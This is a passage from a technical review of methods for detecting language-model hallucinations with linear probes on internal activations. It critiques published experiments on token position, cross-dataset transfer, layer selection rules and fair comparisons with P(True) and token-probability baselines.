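The problem with this evidence is that Luo and colleagues group cases by whether the probe's prediction changes, and a prediction near the cutoff changes more easily than one far from it. Suppose that blocking the question lowers the log-odds of the predicted label by 1.5 in every case. If an answer's log-odds start at 1, they end at −0.5, so the label's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.38 and the prediction flips. If they start at 4, they end at 2.5, and the probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.92. The first answer would count as question-anchored and the second as answer-anchored, and a graph of the probabilities would show a large change for one and a small change for the other, even though blocking the question lowered the log-odds equally for both.

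The later experiments have the same weakness. If answer-anchored cases are simply those the probe classifies with the highest confidence, its predictions for them should also survive token patching and the removal of the question.

One control counts against the explanation that the question-anchored cases are just those near the cutoff. When Luo and colleagues blocked randomly chosen question tokens, the probabilities in both groups changed by similar, small amounts. Any disturbance should move probabilities near the cutoff more, because the sigmoid is steepest there. The exact question tokens therefore seem to matter more for some answers than for others.

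The rule could also mislead if blocking the question pushes almost every prediction towards "wrong", which might happen because an answer looks less supported without its question. Predictions that were already "wrong" would then stay the same, so the rule would class them all as answer-anchored.

This could create the difference in accuracy too. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, half are correct, and a probe labels 500 as correct and is right 80% of the time for each label. Blocking the question flips 60% of the "correct" predictions and none of the others. The question-anchored group then has 300 answers, of which 240 (80%) are correct. The answer-anchored group has 700, of which 260 (37%) are correct. Accuracy differs by 43 points, although the probe works the same way for every answer. Since models tend to know more about popular entities, the same sorting would also produce a gap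 in popularity.

Luo and colleagues also report that a classifier can predict an answer's group from its original activations, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.93 across three models and four datasets. They describe this as the model being aware of the distinction. But the probe computes its score from those same activations, so if the score determines which predictions flip, a second classifier could easily recover the score. The right baseline would be to predict the group from the probe's score alone.

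A more practical argument for the two groups is that using them improves detection. Training a separate probe on each group and combining them raises the AUROC in all 24 tests on six models, by 0.027 on average. Averaging two ordinary probes raises it much less. However, two specialised probes can fit patterns that one linear probe can't, whatever the reason for the split. A fairer control would split the answers according to the original probe's score and train one probe on each part.

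Their other method learns how strongly each attention head should connect the exact answer to the question, and it gains 0.052 on average. This supports the idea that information from the question is useful, although the method has many more trainable parameters than a plain probe.

Luo and colleagues found the same pattern each time they repeated their experiments at the final token and at the token just before the exact answer, using both attention and MLP outputs. This shows that the split doesn't depend on extracting the answer perfectly, but the result at the token before the answer doesn't fit their interpretation well. In "It is Columbia", the activation at "is" contains no information about Columbia having been chosen. If the probe's prediction there doesn't change when information from the question can't reach that token, the signal can't come from the exact answer. It might come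 from the earlier words of the response, or the prediction might be too far from the cutoff to flip.

A better test would measure the change in log-odds instead of the change in label, and compare only answers with similar original scores. The changes should still fall into two clusters, one near zero and one much larger, if there are two mechanisms, and into a single cluster if there is only one. Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that probes depend on the question to different degrees for different answers.

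This weaker claim is compatible with *HALT*. A detector can predict many errors from the question alone, and attention can carry the same information forward to the answer. A question-anchored prediction may therefore be just an estimate of the question's difficulty, read at a later token. The experiment with 30 samples shows that difficulty can't be the whole signal, at least for the four models in that study.

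### Output probabilities and transfer between datasets

Probes don't always just recover token probabilities. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe trained and tested on Winobias had an AUROC of 0.92, while no score based on logits or probabilities exceeded 0.59. But the probe could have learned something specific to Winobias sentences rather than a general signal of truth.

To test for a general signal, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. They reported max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), so a probe that ranked the answers backwards could still score well. This can overstate how useful a probe would be in practice, because a user facing a new kind of question wouldn't know the ranking was reversed. A useless probe with an AUROC of 0.47 by chance would also be reported as 0.53.

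On datasets they hadn't been trained on, the probes rarely beat the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, a score that requires no training. Most of the probes' AUROCs were above 0.5, which on its own could suggest a common signal, but subtracting the AUROC of the lowest logit left very little. The general pattern was similar for all four models.

Most of the exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among the three datasets that test recall, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which require common sense. Probes also transferred to some extent from TriviaQA to Math but not the other way, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They concluded that models encode several skill-specific kinds of truthfulness instead of a single universal one.

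Bhatnagar and colleagues report much better transfer. When they trained their detector for Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset and tested it on another, most AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93. This conflicts less with Orgad and colleagues' results than it seems to, because all four of Bhatnagar and colleagues' datasets test knowledge and three consist of short factual questions. Much of the transfer is therefore between similar tasks, where Orgad and colleagues also found some success. Bhatnagar and colleagues didn't subtract a token-probability score either, so it's unclear how much of the transfer goes beyond what the probabilities would provide.

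A transferred probe and the lowest logit might both reach an AUROC of 0.70 while detecting different errors, so subtracting one AUROC from the other can't show that the two scores use the same information. If they do detect different errors, combining them would work better than using either alone. The direct test is to train a classifier on the logit score, add the transferred probe's score as a second input, and see whether the AUROC rises on new questions. If it doesn't, the part of the signal that carries over between tasks is probably just the model's confidence in its words.

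### Errors in text that another model wrote

If the signal came from information a model has only about its own answers, a different model shouldn't be able to detect the errors. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tested this with an "observer", a model that reads a text it didn't write. They gave a Gemma 2 model a news article followed by a summary, to which an OpenAI model had added a sentence that was either faithful to the article or contained an invented detail. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token, usually a full stop.

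The F1 score combines the share of flagged sentences that are wrong with the share of wrong sentences that the detector flags. The probe scored 0.99 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles. ContraTales is a set of short stories whose endings may contradict an earlier fact, such as when a bald character goes for a haircut. On these stories, the probe scored 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter model.

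The ContraTales results are less impressive than they look. If half of the endings are contradictory, a detector that flags every ending gets an F1 score of 0.67.

Detection by an observer supports the explanation based on fit, since the probe appears to detect whether a sentence agrees with the text before it. The signal could still come from output probabilities, because an observer assigns a probability to every word it reads, and an invented detail will often be unlikely given the article.

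A model that processes its own finished answer computes the same activations as it would if someone else had written those words, so the activations contain no separate record of who wrote the text. However, a model tends to generate words that its own activations make likely, so it might assign a higher probability to its own errors than to errors in text written by someone else.

The false sentences could also look odd by themselves, because the researchers had asked for a made-up factual detail in each one, and such sentences may be unusually specific. The baselines included word overlap with the article, unfamiliar names and attention patterns, but none was a probe that saw only the new sentence, which would have been equivalent to the answer-only test from Luo and colleagues. The probe transferred well between the two news datasets, but similar instructions produced the false sentences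 in both, so any telltale style would have transferred as well.

Another experiment suggests that the probe partly distinguishes new text from repeated text. O'Neill and colleagues trained a probe on the smallest Gemma 2 model and added the probe's direction to the model's activations while it was summarising. At the highest strength, GPT-4.1 judged 86% of the summaries to contain hallucinations, and fewer than 5% were repetitive. At the same strength in the opposite direction, it judged 35% to contain hallucinations, but 84% were repetitive. When they ran a probe on a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest-scoring passages were also consistently repetitive.

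Repetition of earlier text helps distinguish faithful sentences from errors in news summaries, because faithful sentences mostly reuse names and facts from the article. It helps less when a story contradicts itself using words that have already appeared, which may be why the scores on ContraTales are so much lower.

All of these errors conflict with a supplied text or lack support in it. The researchers didn't test claims that can only be checked with outside knowledge. The nearest evidence on such claims comes from Han and colleagues, whose probes on smaller Llama models detected errors in the 405B model's claims when the smaller models read each claim as a separate statement. So for factual claims that name their subject, a probe can detect many errors without access to the question or to the activations of the model that made the claims.

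## How probe accuracy changes with layer, and how a layer is chosen

Layer choice can matter almost as much as token choice. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* compares seven rules for picking a layer, with the probe at the last generated token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best rule gave an average AUROC of 0.725 over five question-answering datasets, and the worst gave 0.603.

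Findings differ on which layers give the most accurate probes, although researchers often say that the error signal is strongest in the middle layers. Orgad and colleagues report that "middle to later layers" often give the most accurate probes. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, the best layer is always an intermediate one, but its position varies a lot between datasets and models. Neither result rules out useful probes at the final layer.

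### Where probes work best

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured how much less accurate probes are when the layer is poorly chosen. They took correct and hallucinated responses from three datasets, rather than generating them with the models, and trained logistic regression probes on the last token of each response. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of 32 for Mistral-7B, and 18 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B.

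Averaged over the three models and three datasets, AUROC was 0.952 at the best layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last layer, so always using the middle layer lowered AUROC by 0.011 and always using the last lowered it by 0.034. Accuracy changes slowly near the peak. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, layer 18 was the best, but layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93. When the curve is this flat, chance alone could move the best layer by two or three places, so some of the reported variation in the best layer between datasets may not be meaningful.

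These layer numbers may not apply to a model's own answers. In a small test on 817 answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues scored each answer along the direction that separated correct from hallucinated responses in the supplied text. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. The test was only about the direction, but if generated answers need a different direction, they might also need a different layer.

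In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how layers affect accuracy by removing them from a detector. The detector uses one number per layer rather than the activations themselves. This number measures how far the layer's change to the residual stream departs from its attention pattern. A low number suggests that attention accounts for the change, and a high one suggests that the MLP added something else. A small neural network takes these numbers, averaged over tokens, and predicts whether the response is wrong.

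The table shows how much the detector's AUROC fell on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, when each group of layers was left out. With all layers included, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84.

| Layers removed | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–13) | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Middle (15–28) | 0.066 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.080 |
| Deep (29–41) | 0.115 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

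Removing the middle layers did the most damage on three datasets, but on HaluEval the deep layers mattered much more. The test shows which layers make changes that the others can't replace, but not which layer a probe should use, because the activation at layer 40 still contains whatever layers 15 to 28 added, unless a later layer has removed it.

In some models, the signal may not peak in the middle layers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran true and false statements through several Llama models and measured the ratio of the variance between the true and false groups to the variance within them at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio peaked at layer 12, counting from 0. In Llama-2-7B, it had a clear peak only for statements about Spanish–English translation and stayed low for the other topics.

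A low ratio doesn't mean that a probe will fail. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers, each with a variance of 1 within both groups, and the group averages differ in only one number, by 2. The variance between groups is then 1 and the total variance within them is 4,096, a ratio of about 0.0002. If that number follows a bell curve within each group, it still separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.92. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged 83% accuracy on unfamiliar topics with Llama 2, so a missing peak in this ratio is weak evidence that Llama-2-7B lacks a usable signal, and better evidence that the signal takes up a small part of the activation.

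In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) place their probe much later by default, at 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their probe scores individual tokens in long responses to find invented names, dates and citations, rather than judging a short answer.

The paper's own search for the best layer only partly supports this default. It picked layer 22 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, well short of 95% depth, and layer 29 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Qwen model has only 28 layers, so 29 makes sense only if the embedding counts as layer 1, which would make 29 the final layer. That would contradict the claim that the best layer is always intermediate. But the search tried at most eight layers per model. The paper's main results also report identical AUC and accuracy, to four decimal places, for all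 eight combinations of probe and dataset. These are different measures, so the match is almost certainly a mistake, and the Qwen result needs an independent check.

### Why the last layers might do worse

The usual explanation is that the last layers prepare the model's next token. After the model writes "Hartford", the next token might be a comma or a full stop, and whether Hartford is the right answer has little to do with which comes next. Information about wording may therefore make the error signal harder for a probe to detect in the last layers.

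*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* supports this idea with measurements of intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers are needed to locate any point in a set. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers can locate any point on the sheet. The intrinsic dimension of a model's activations tends to peak in the intermediate layers and often peaks again, at a higher value, near the output. The paper hypothesizes that the first peak comes from abstract meaning and the second from the details of wording that the model needs for its next token.

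To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the layer of the first peak and at three layers on each side. When the probes predicted whether answers were correct, the peak layer was best on three of the five datasets, and the layer after it was slightly better on the other two. The researchers also tried three tests of meaning. On two, sorting news articles by topic and spotting sentences with a random noun or verb swapped in, all seven layers scored within 0.01 of each other. On the third, sorting Wikipedia descriptions into 14 categories such as artists and buildings, the score was about 0.84 at the peak layer and the one before it, then fell steadily to 0.775 three layers past the peak.

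That drop fits the hypothesis, but the evidence about the last layers is weak because no probe used a layer more than three past the first peak. The correctness scores also fluctuate between layers. On the PsiLoQA dataset, the score falls from 0.885 at the peak layer to 0.792 at the next one, then recovers to 0.873 two layers later. The signal is unlikely to weaken and recover so quickly, so unstable probe training is a more likely cause.

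The paper also tested a vision model trained to classify images. In that model, accuracy on a new classification task rose all the way to the final layer. This fits the explanation, since the model's last layers prepare a classification rather than a next word, but the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

Part of the last layer's disadvantage may come from how researchers fit their probes. Lee and colleagues tested this on instruction-tuned models by making the penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger. The last-layer probe improved from 0.889 to 0.921 and the best-layer probe from 0.935 to 0.957, so the gap between them shrank by about a fifth, from 0.046 to 0.036.

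Probes may also do well at the middle layers because of what those layers add to the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MLPs had the most influence on the residual stream at around layers 10 to 15, and attention had the most influence again after layer 21. Other research suggests that MLPs supply the facts a model has memorised. If so, the model can't compare its answer with a memorised fact until the middle layers have retrieved it. This could explain why probe accuracy rises toward the middle layers, but not why it falls afterwards.

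A fairly simple measurement could show what the last layers do to the signal. A researcher would take the direction that a probe uses at its best layer and measure, at each later layer, how far apart right and wrong answers lie along it and how widely each group is spread. If the groups move closer together, the later layers are removing the signal, but if the distance stays the same and the spread grows, they are making the signal harder to detect by adding variation within each group.

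### Choosing a single layer

The simplest method is to choose a layer in advance, such as the middle one. Lee and colleagues recommend this for people who have no labeled data. But training a logistic regression probe requires labeled data, which can also be used to choose the layer.

A researcher who has labels can train a probe at every layer and compare the probes on validation answers, as Orgad and colleagues did. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* includes a version of the method that picks the layer with the lowest validation loss (the average of the quantity that training minimises).

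The layer with the lowest loss doesn't always have the highest AUROC. Suppose one probe gives every wrong answer a 60% chance of being wrong and every correct answer a 40% chance. It ranks the answers perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, but its loss is 0.51. Another probe always assigns 95% probability to its prediction and is right 95% of the time. Its loss is only 0.20, but its mistakes bring its AUROC below 1. If the goal is a high AUROC, choosing the layer by validation AUROC makes more sense, but that isn't among the paper's seven rules.

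Four of the other rules use properties that earlier research had linked to useful layers. They pick the layer whose activations spread most evenly over many directions, the one whose activations change direction least from token to token, the one that gives the probe the largest training gradients relative to its weights, or the one where those gradients are most consistent. None worked reliably. The rule based on consistent gradients produced the 0.603 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is lower than the 0.620 from a simple measure of word overlap that uses no probe.

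### The first effective peak

The last two rules use intrinsic dimension. One picks the layer where it is highest, which is often a very late layer. The other, which the paper proposes, is called the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID) and picks the layer at the earlier peak, in the intermediate layers.

To estimate the dimension at one layer, the method takes the activation for each answer and finds the two other activations that lie closest to it. If their distances are r₁ and r₂, it computes

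μ = r₂ / r₁.

In a space of d dimensions, the probability that μ is greater than some value x is

P(μ > x) = x^(−d).

Half of the ratios are therefore above 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. The two distances tend to be more nearly equal when there are more dimensions. The method collects the ratios for thousands of answers and finds the d that fits them best, without using any labels.

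This gives one dimension d(l) for each layer l. The rule then goes through the peaks, which are layers with a higher value than both neighbours, from the first layer to the last. It throws out a peak at layer l if the values rise at every step from the next layer to layer l + w and end above the peak:

d(l+1) < d(l+2) < … < d(l+w) and d(l) < d(l+w).

The rule is meant to skip a small early bump that appears while the dimension is still rising. It selects the layer at the first remaining peak, or at the earliest original peak if none remain.

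Suppose a 12-layer model has dimensions of 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 16, 15, 14, 15, 18, 20 and 17, and w is 3. The first peak is 10, at layer 2. The next three values are 9, 11 and 13, which rise steadily and end above 10, so the rule rejects this peak. The second peak is 16, at layer 6. The next three values are 15, 14 and 15, so the rule keeps this peak and chooses layer 6. A rule that picked the highest dimension would choose layer 11.

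A larger w, which makes the rule look further ahead, can make it less strict about early bumps. With w = 7, the rule would throw out layer 2 only if the dimension rose at every step from layer 3 to layer 9. It doesn't, so the rule would keep the small bump and choose layer 2. In the paper's tests, w made little difference on most datasets. The researchers used 7 for most models and 3 for the smallest, so the rule involves some tuning.

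On question answering, choosing the layer by FEPoID works about as well as choosing it by validation loss. The first two columns of numbers give the average AUROC over five datasets with the probe at the last generated token. The last column gives FEPoID's lead over validation loss with the probe at the end of the first sentence instead.

| Model | FEPoID | Validation loss | FEPoID's lead, first sentence |
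|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.7253 | 0.7250 | 0.0004 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 0.8531 | 0.8457 | 0.0023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.7895 | 0.7853 | 0.0058 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7542 | 0.7536 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.7061 | 0.7105 | 0.0060 |

FEPoID and validation loss are tied on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their AUROCs differ by 0.0003, and even with 10,000 test answers, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.004 or 0.005, more than ten times that difference. The differences on single datasets are larger. Validation loss was better by 0.035 on TriviaQA, while FEPoID was better by 0.021 on SQuAD and 0.013 on HotpotQA. The paper says that FEPoID consistently finds a layer at or near the best one, but on TriviaQA the layer it chose scored at least 0.035 below the best. On Mistral, nearly all of FEPoID's lead comes from two datasets, CoQA and PsiLoQA.

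FEPoID has a clearer advantage on summaries. The researchers had models summarise documents from HaluEval and CNN/Daily Mail, and a separate model judged whether the summaries were accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FEPoID's average AUROC was 0.608, compared with 0.591 for validation loss. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the averages were 0.771 and 0.712, and FEPoID led by more than 0.05 on each dataset.

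It isn't clear why choosing a layer by validation loss works so badly there. The validation sets had only 800 and 1,000 summaries, so a validation AUROC near 0.76 would have a standard error of at least 0.015. That much noise could lead to a slightly worse layer, but it probably doesn't explain a drop of 0.05 both times. Loss may also be a poor guide when the signal is weak, since a probe can keep its loss low by giving every summary about the same probability. Choosing by validation AUROC would show whether the problem comes from using loss or from using labels.

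Speed isn't a strong reason to prefer FEPoID. For all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it took about 10 seconds per dataset, and validation loss took about 30. Both are trivial compared with the time needed to generate and label 10,000 answers. There is little reason, then, to give up ordinary validation for short answers. FEPoID is worth trying for summaries, although the evidence comes from two models and two datasets.

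### Combining several layers

A detector can also use several layers at once. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, by Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, describes a detector called CLAP that takes the activations of the last token in the response from every layer. It reduces each activation to 128 numbers and feeds them, in layer order, to a small transformer. The transformer learns how much weight to give each layer, and the weights can differ between responses.

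The CLAP paper mainly compares CLAP with probes on the last layer. When trained and tested on ordinary greedy responses, CLAP beat the linear last-layer probe by 0.013 on average over five models. But the last layer is usually a poor choice, so a probe on a better-chosen single layer might have done as well as CLAP.

Twenty tests compared CLAP with both the last layer and a layer chosen on validation data, using training and test questions from different datasets. Averaged over the five models, CLAP's AUC was 3.9% higher than the last layer's but only 1.4% higher than the chosen layer's, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the newest model, it was 1.6% lower. Most of the apparent benefit of combining layers therefore came from comparing CLAP with the last layer, which is a weak baseline.

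Another test, on the original Llama 7B, joined all the layers' activations end to end and trained a linear classifier on the result. The classifier scored 0.831 on TriviaQA and 0.871 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.820 and 0.866 for the better of two versions of CLAP. CLAP did better in one of two tests on unfamiliar data, but both methods scored below 0.58 in both tests, too close to chance to be useful.

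Lee and colleagues propose a simpler method called LayerMix. It scores a logistic regression probe at every layer using five-fold cross-validation on the training data. It then takes the five layers with the highest average AUROC, trains a probe on each, and averages the five probabilities. The chosen layers are usually next to each other. Scoring every layer and training the final probes takes about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples.

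These are the average AUROCs over the same three models and three datasets as before:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| CLAP | 0.928 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average over all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer on the test data | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

CLAP did worse than a plain probe on the middle layer. The comparison is slightly uneven, because CLAP trained on two thirds of the data in each round and the other methods trained on four fifths. CLAP also has far more weights to learn than a single logistic regression, so the smaller training set probably hurt it more.

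LayerMix is useful mainly because it removes the need to find the single best layer. Averaging helps most when the probes make different mistakes, and probes on neighbouring layers make mostly the same ones, so a gain of only 0.002 over the best layer isn't surprising. LayerMix matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 tests across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. All of these tests used supplied text, so it is still unclear how well LayerMix works on a model's own answers.

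A detector can also measure how activations change or agree from layer to layer, instead of combining them. The detector from Zhang and colleagues does this, and it beat Azaria and Mitchell's classifier in ten of twelve tests. It lost on TriviaQA for two of the three models, by 0.054 and 0.033. *Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) summarises the agreement between layers in a compact set of scores. On familiar data, this method came within 1.8 percentage points of probing in average area under the precision-recall curve, and it did better than probing on datasets it hadn't trained on. The relations between layers may therefore carry over to new data better than the activations do.

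### How choosing a layer on test data inflates the score

The best single layer in the table above is an oracle layer, meaning the one that scored highest on the test data. A user couldn't know in advance which layer that would be. Its score also tends to be too high, because a layer can rank first partly by luck.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a probe at any of them has a true AUROC of 0.80. The test set is small, so each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 32 will be about 2.07 standard errors too high on average:

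2.07 × 0.02 ≈ 0.04.

The researcher would report an AUROC of about 0.84 for a probe whose true AUROC is 0.80, even though the chosen layer is no better than the others. If the researcher also tried five token positions, there would be 160 combinations, and the highest score would be about 0.05 too high.

Real layers don't have independent errors. Every probe faces the same test answers, and each layer's activation is the previous one plus whatever the new layer adds. If the test set happens to contain many easy answers, all 32 scores go up together. That makes every score too high, but it doesn't help one layer beat another. Only the part of the error that differs between layers matters for the choice. If any two layers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation becomes

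2.07 × 0.02 × √(1 − ρ).

The inflation is 0.029 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.013 with a correlation of 0.9. It shrinks further when many layers are clearly worse than the best, because those layers are unlikely to score highest by chance. If only five layers have a realistic chance of scoring highest, the factor of 2.07 drops to 1.16, and the inflation with a correlation of 0.9 is about 0.007.

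A larger test set also reduces this inflation. With 10,000 answers and a standard error of 0.004, choosing the best layer would inflate the score by only 0.008, even if there were 32 independent layers. The question-answering test sets in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* had between 7,405 and 10,000 questions, so luck can't explain much of the difference between its best and worst layers. Luck is a more serious problem in studies with a few hundred test answers.

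Choosing the layer on separate validation data removes this bias. Luck can still affect which layer scores highest on the validation answers, but that luck doesn't carry over to the test answers. The chosen layer may not be the best one, so the test score can be a little lower than the best layer's true AUROC, but it is a fair estimate for the layer a user would have chosen. Orgad and colleagues chose their layers this way, so their AUROCs aren't inflated in this way. The same precaution applies to everything else the researcher tunes, including the token position and the penalty on large weights. Tuning these on the test data would favor the probe in a comparison with a baseline that has nothing to tune.

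When data is scarce, nested cross-validation can also keep the choice of layers separate from the test. An inner round of splits chooses the layers, and an outer round tests the result on answers that weren't used to choose them. Lee and colleagues checked LayerMix with a stricter version of this procedure and found an optimistic bias of at most 0.010, which they called negligible. That is small next to an AUROC of 0.954, but it could be five times LayerMix's lead over the best single layer and nearly as large as its lead of 0.013 over the middle layer.

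### Does the best layer depend on the token?

The best layer for a probe probably depends on which token it reads, because a token can only use information about an earlier token that previous layers have computed. Suppose layer 15 is the first whose activation at the answer, "Hartford", shows whether the answer is right. Attention can't copy that information to a later token, "city", before layer 16, and may do so much later. If a probe at "city" depends on information copied from the answer, its best layer should be later than the best layer at "Hartford".

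Studies of Llama-3.1-8B that probe different tokens report different layers. Bao and colleagues favour layer 12 for the last token of a statement, Lee and colleagues get the best results at layer 14 for the last token of a supplied response, and Liang and Wang pick layer 22 of the instruct version for tokens throughout a long text. These results don't isolate the effect of the token, because the studies also use different data and measures of success, and may number the layers differently.

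*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* tests two tokens in the same responses, which gives a small clue about whether the selected layer depends on the token. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CoQA, selecting the layer by validation loss or by FEPoID gives the same AUROC at the last generated token, 0.6705, so both rules almost certainly selected the same layer. At the end of the first sentence, the AUROC is 0.8621 with validation loss and 0.8581 with FEPoID, so the two rules selected different layers. At least one rule must therefore have selected a different layer when the token changed. But these two AUROCs differ by only 0.004, so the two layers may be equally good.

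Until there is better evidence, the safest approach is to choose the layer separately for each token, as Orgad and colleagues did. If a researcher uses the last token's best layer for the answer token too, the comparison could be unfair, because a probe on the answer token may be more accurate at a different layer.

Anyone with activations saved from every layer could measure this effect by choosing the best layer for each token on validation data, then testing each token at both layers. If using the other token's layer lowers the AUROC by less than about 0.005, one layer is enough for both tokens. A larger drop would mean that earlier comparisons between tokens at a single fixed layer need to be repeated.

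## Comparing probes with verbal confidence and token probabilities on equal terms

In the same published results, a probe's AUROC on arithmetic problems is either 0.14 or 0.44 higher than that of P(True), depending on which versions of the two methods are compared. Most of the difference between these two figures comes from giving one method an advantage that the other could also have had, and is unrelated to whether activations contain more information than the model's judgement of its own answer.

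### Where the methods differ

The methods can differ in how much of the response they use. A probe at the token "Hartford" can't use the later words "an iconic city", but a P(True) prompt that quotes the whole response includes them. A researcher can remove this difference by cutting each response at one point and using only the text up to that point for every method.

Probes and token probabilities can also use different tokens. The mean probability over a 50-token response mostly reflects tokens outside the answer, while a probe at the exact answer uses a token within it. Restricting the probabilities to the exact answer tokens removes this mismatch. The probe still uses activations rather than probabilities, but the comparison is meant to measure that difference.

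Labeled data is harder to equalise. A probe may learn from 10,000 labeled answers, while P(True) in its simplest form uses none. A probe can't work without labels, but the rival methods can have them too. A researcher can put labeled examples in the P(True) prompt, or fit a small logistic regression to a few scores:

p(wrong) = sigmoid(w₁ · lowest probability + w₂ · mean probability + w₃ · length + b).

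P(True) and token probabilities have the advantage of working without labels, so their scores without labels are worth reporting as well.

The last difference is tuning. Researchers often choose a probe's layer and token from hundreds of combinations, then use the first P(True) prompt that they find in an earlier paper. They could use the same validation data to choose between prompts, or between the lowest and the mean probability. (Making either choice on the test data inflates the score, just as it does with layers.)

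A comparison is matched if every method judges the same answer text and is scored against the same labels, and the researcher has removed or stated any differences in training data and tuning.

### P(True) with and without the exact answer

Orgad and colleagues tested two versions of P(True), one whose prompt shows the model its whole response as the proposed answer and one that shows only the exact answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on Math, the table gives the probe's lead over P(True) in each of four possible comparisons.

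| | P(True), whole response (0.48) | P(True), exact answer (0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token (0.74) | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Probe, exact answer (0.92) | 0.44 | 0.32 |

In a fair comparison, the probe leads P(True) by 0.26 when neither uses answer extraction and by 0.32 when both do. The lead of 0.44 comes from using extraction only for the probe, and the lead of 0.14 comes from using it only for P(True).

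Even the comparison that gives 0.32 isn't fully matched. If the model wrote out its working before the final number, the activation at that number can include information from the working, but the P(True) prompt contains only the question and the number. A prompt that included the response up to the end of the answer would give P(True) the same text as the probe. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 labeled problems, while the P(True) prompt had no examples.

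Applying P(True) to only the exact answer raises its AUROC by 0.03 on average across all ten datasets and four models. It helps in 24 of the 40 dataset-model pairs and hurts in 10. The probe gains more from the same change, about 0.09. The probe at the exact answer beats both versions of P(True) in all 40 pairs, and its average lead over the exact-answer version is 0.26. The smallest lead is 0.01, for base Llama-3-8B on Winogrande, where both methods perform poorly.

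On Winobias with Mistral-7B-Instruct, extraction lowers the AUROC of P(True) from 0.45 to 0.40. Both figures are below 0.5, so the model tends to rate its wrong answers as more likely to be true than its correct ones. If a researcher reversed the ranking, the AUROCs would be 0.55 and 0.60, and extraction would count as an improvement. The reversal requires labels, because a user without them has no way to know that the ranking is backwards. (Each figure varies by about 0.02 between runs, so part of the change may be noise.)

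### Token probabilities

The main results table from Orgad and colleagues includes logit-based baselines, but the probability-based ones appear only in the appendix. A token's probability, unlike its logit, depends on the logits of the alternative tokens as well. With only two candidate tokens, a token with a logit of 20 has a probability of 0.88 if the other's logit is 18, but 0.50 if the other's is also 20.

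The omission makes little difference for the instruct models, which are the only ones in the main table. For the base models, it leaves out the strongest alternative to the probe. On TriviaQA with base Mistral-7B, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens has an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the lowest logit and 0.84 for the probe. With base Llama-3-8B, the lowest probability and the probe tie at 0.82. For trivia answers from these two models, a probe trained on 10,000 labeled answers does no better than a score computed directly from the token probabilities.

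On Winobias with base Mistral-7B, the probe scores 0.89 and the lowest probability scores 0.58. The next table shows the probe's average lead over the lowest probability when both use only the exact answer.

| Task | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Movies) | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Questions with supporting text | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Pronouns and inference (Winobias, Winogrande, NLI) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
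| Math | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| IMDB | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The pattern may arise because a model that hasn't learned a fact spreads its probability over several names, so whichever name it writes has a low probability. On Winobias, a model that follows a gender stereotype may write the stereotypical profession with high probability whether or not the sentence supports it, so its errors would have probabilities as high as those of its correct answers.

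Comparing probes and token probabilities on different tokens can reverse the result. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the lowest token probability scores 0.59 over the whole response and 0.74 over the exact answer, while the probe scores 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the exact answer. Using the exact answer only for the probabilities would put them ahead by 0.03, while using it only for the probe would put the probe ahead by 0.26. The probe leads by 0.11 when both methods use the exact answer and by 0.12 when neither does.

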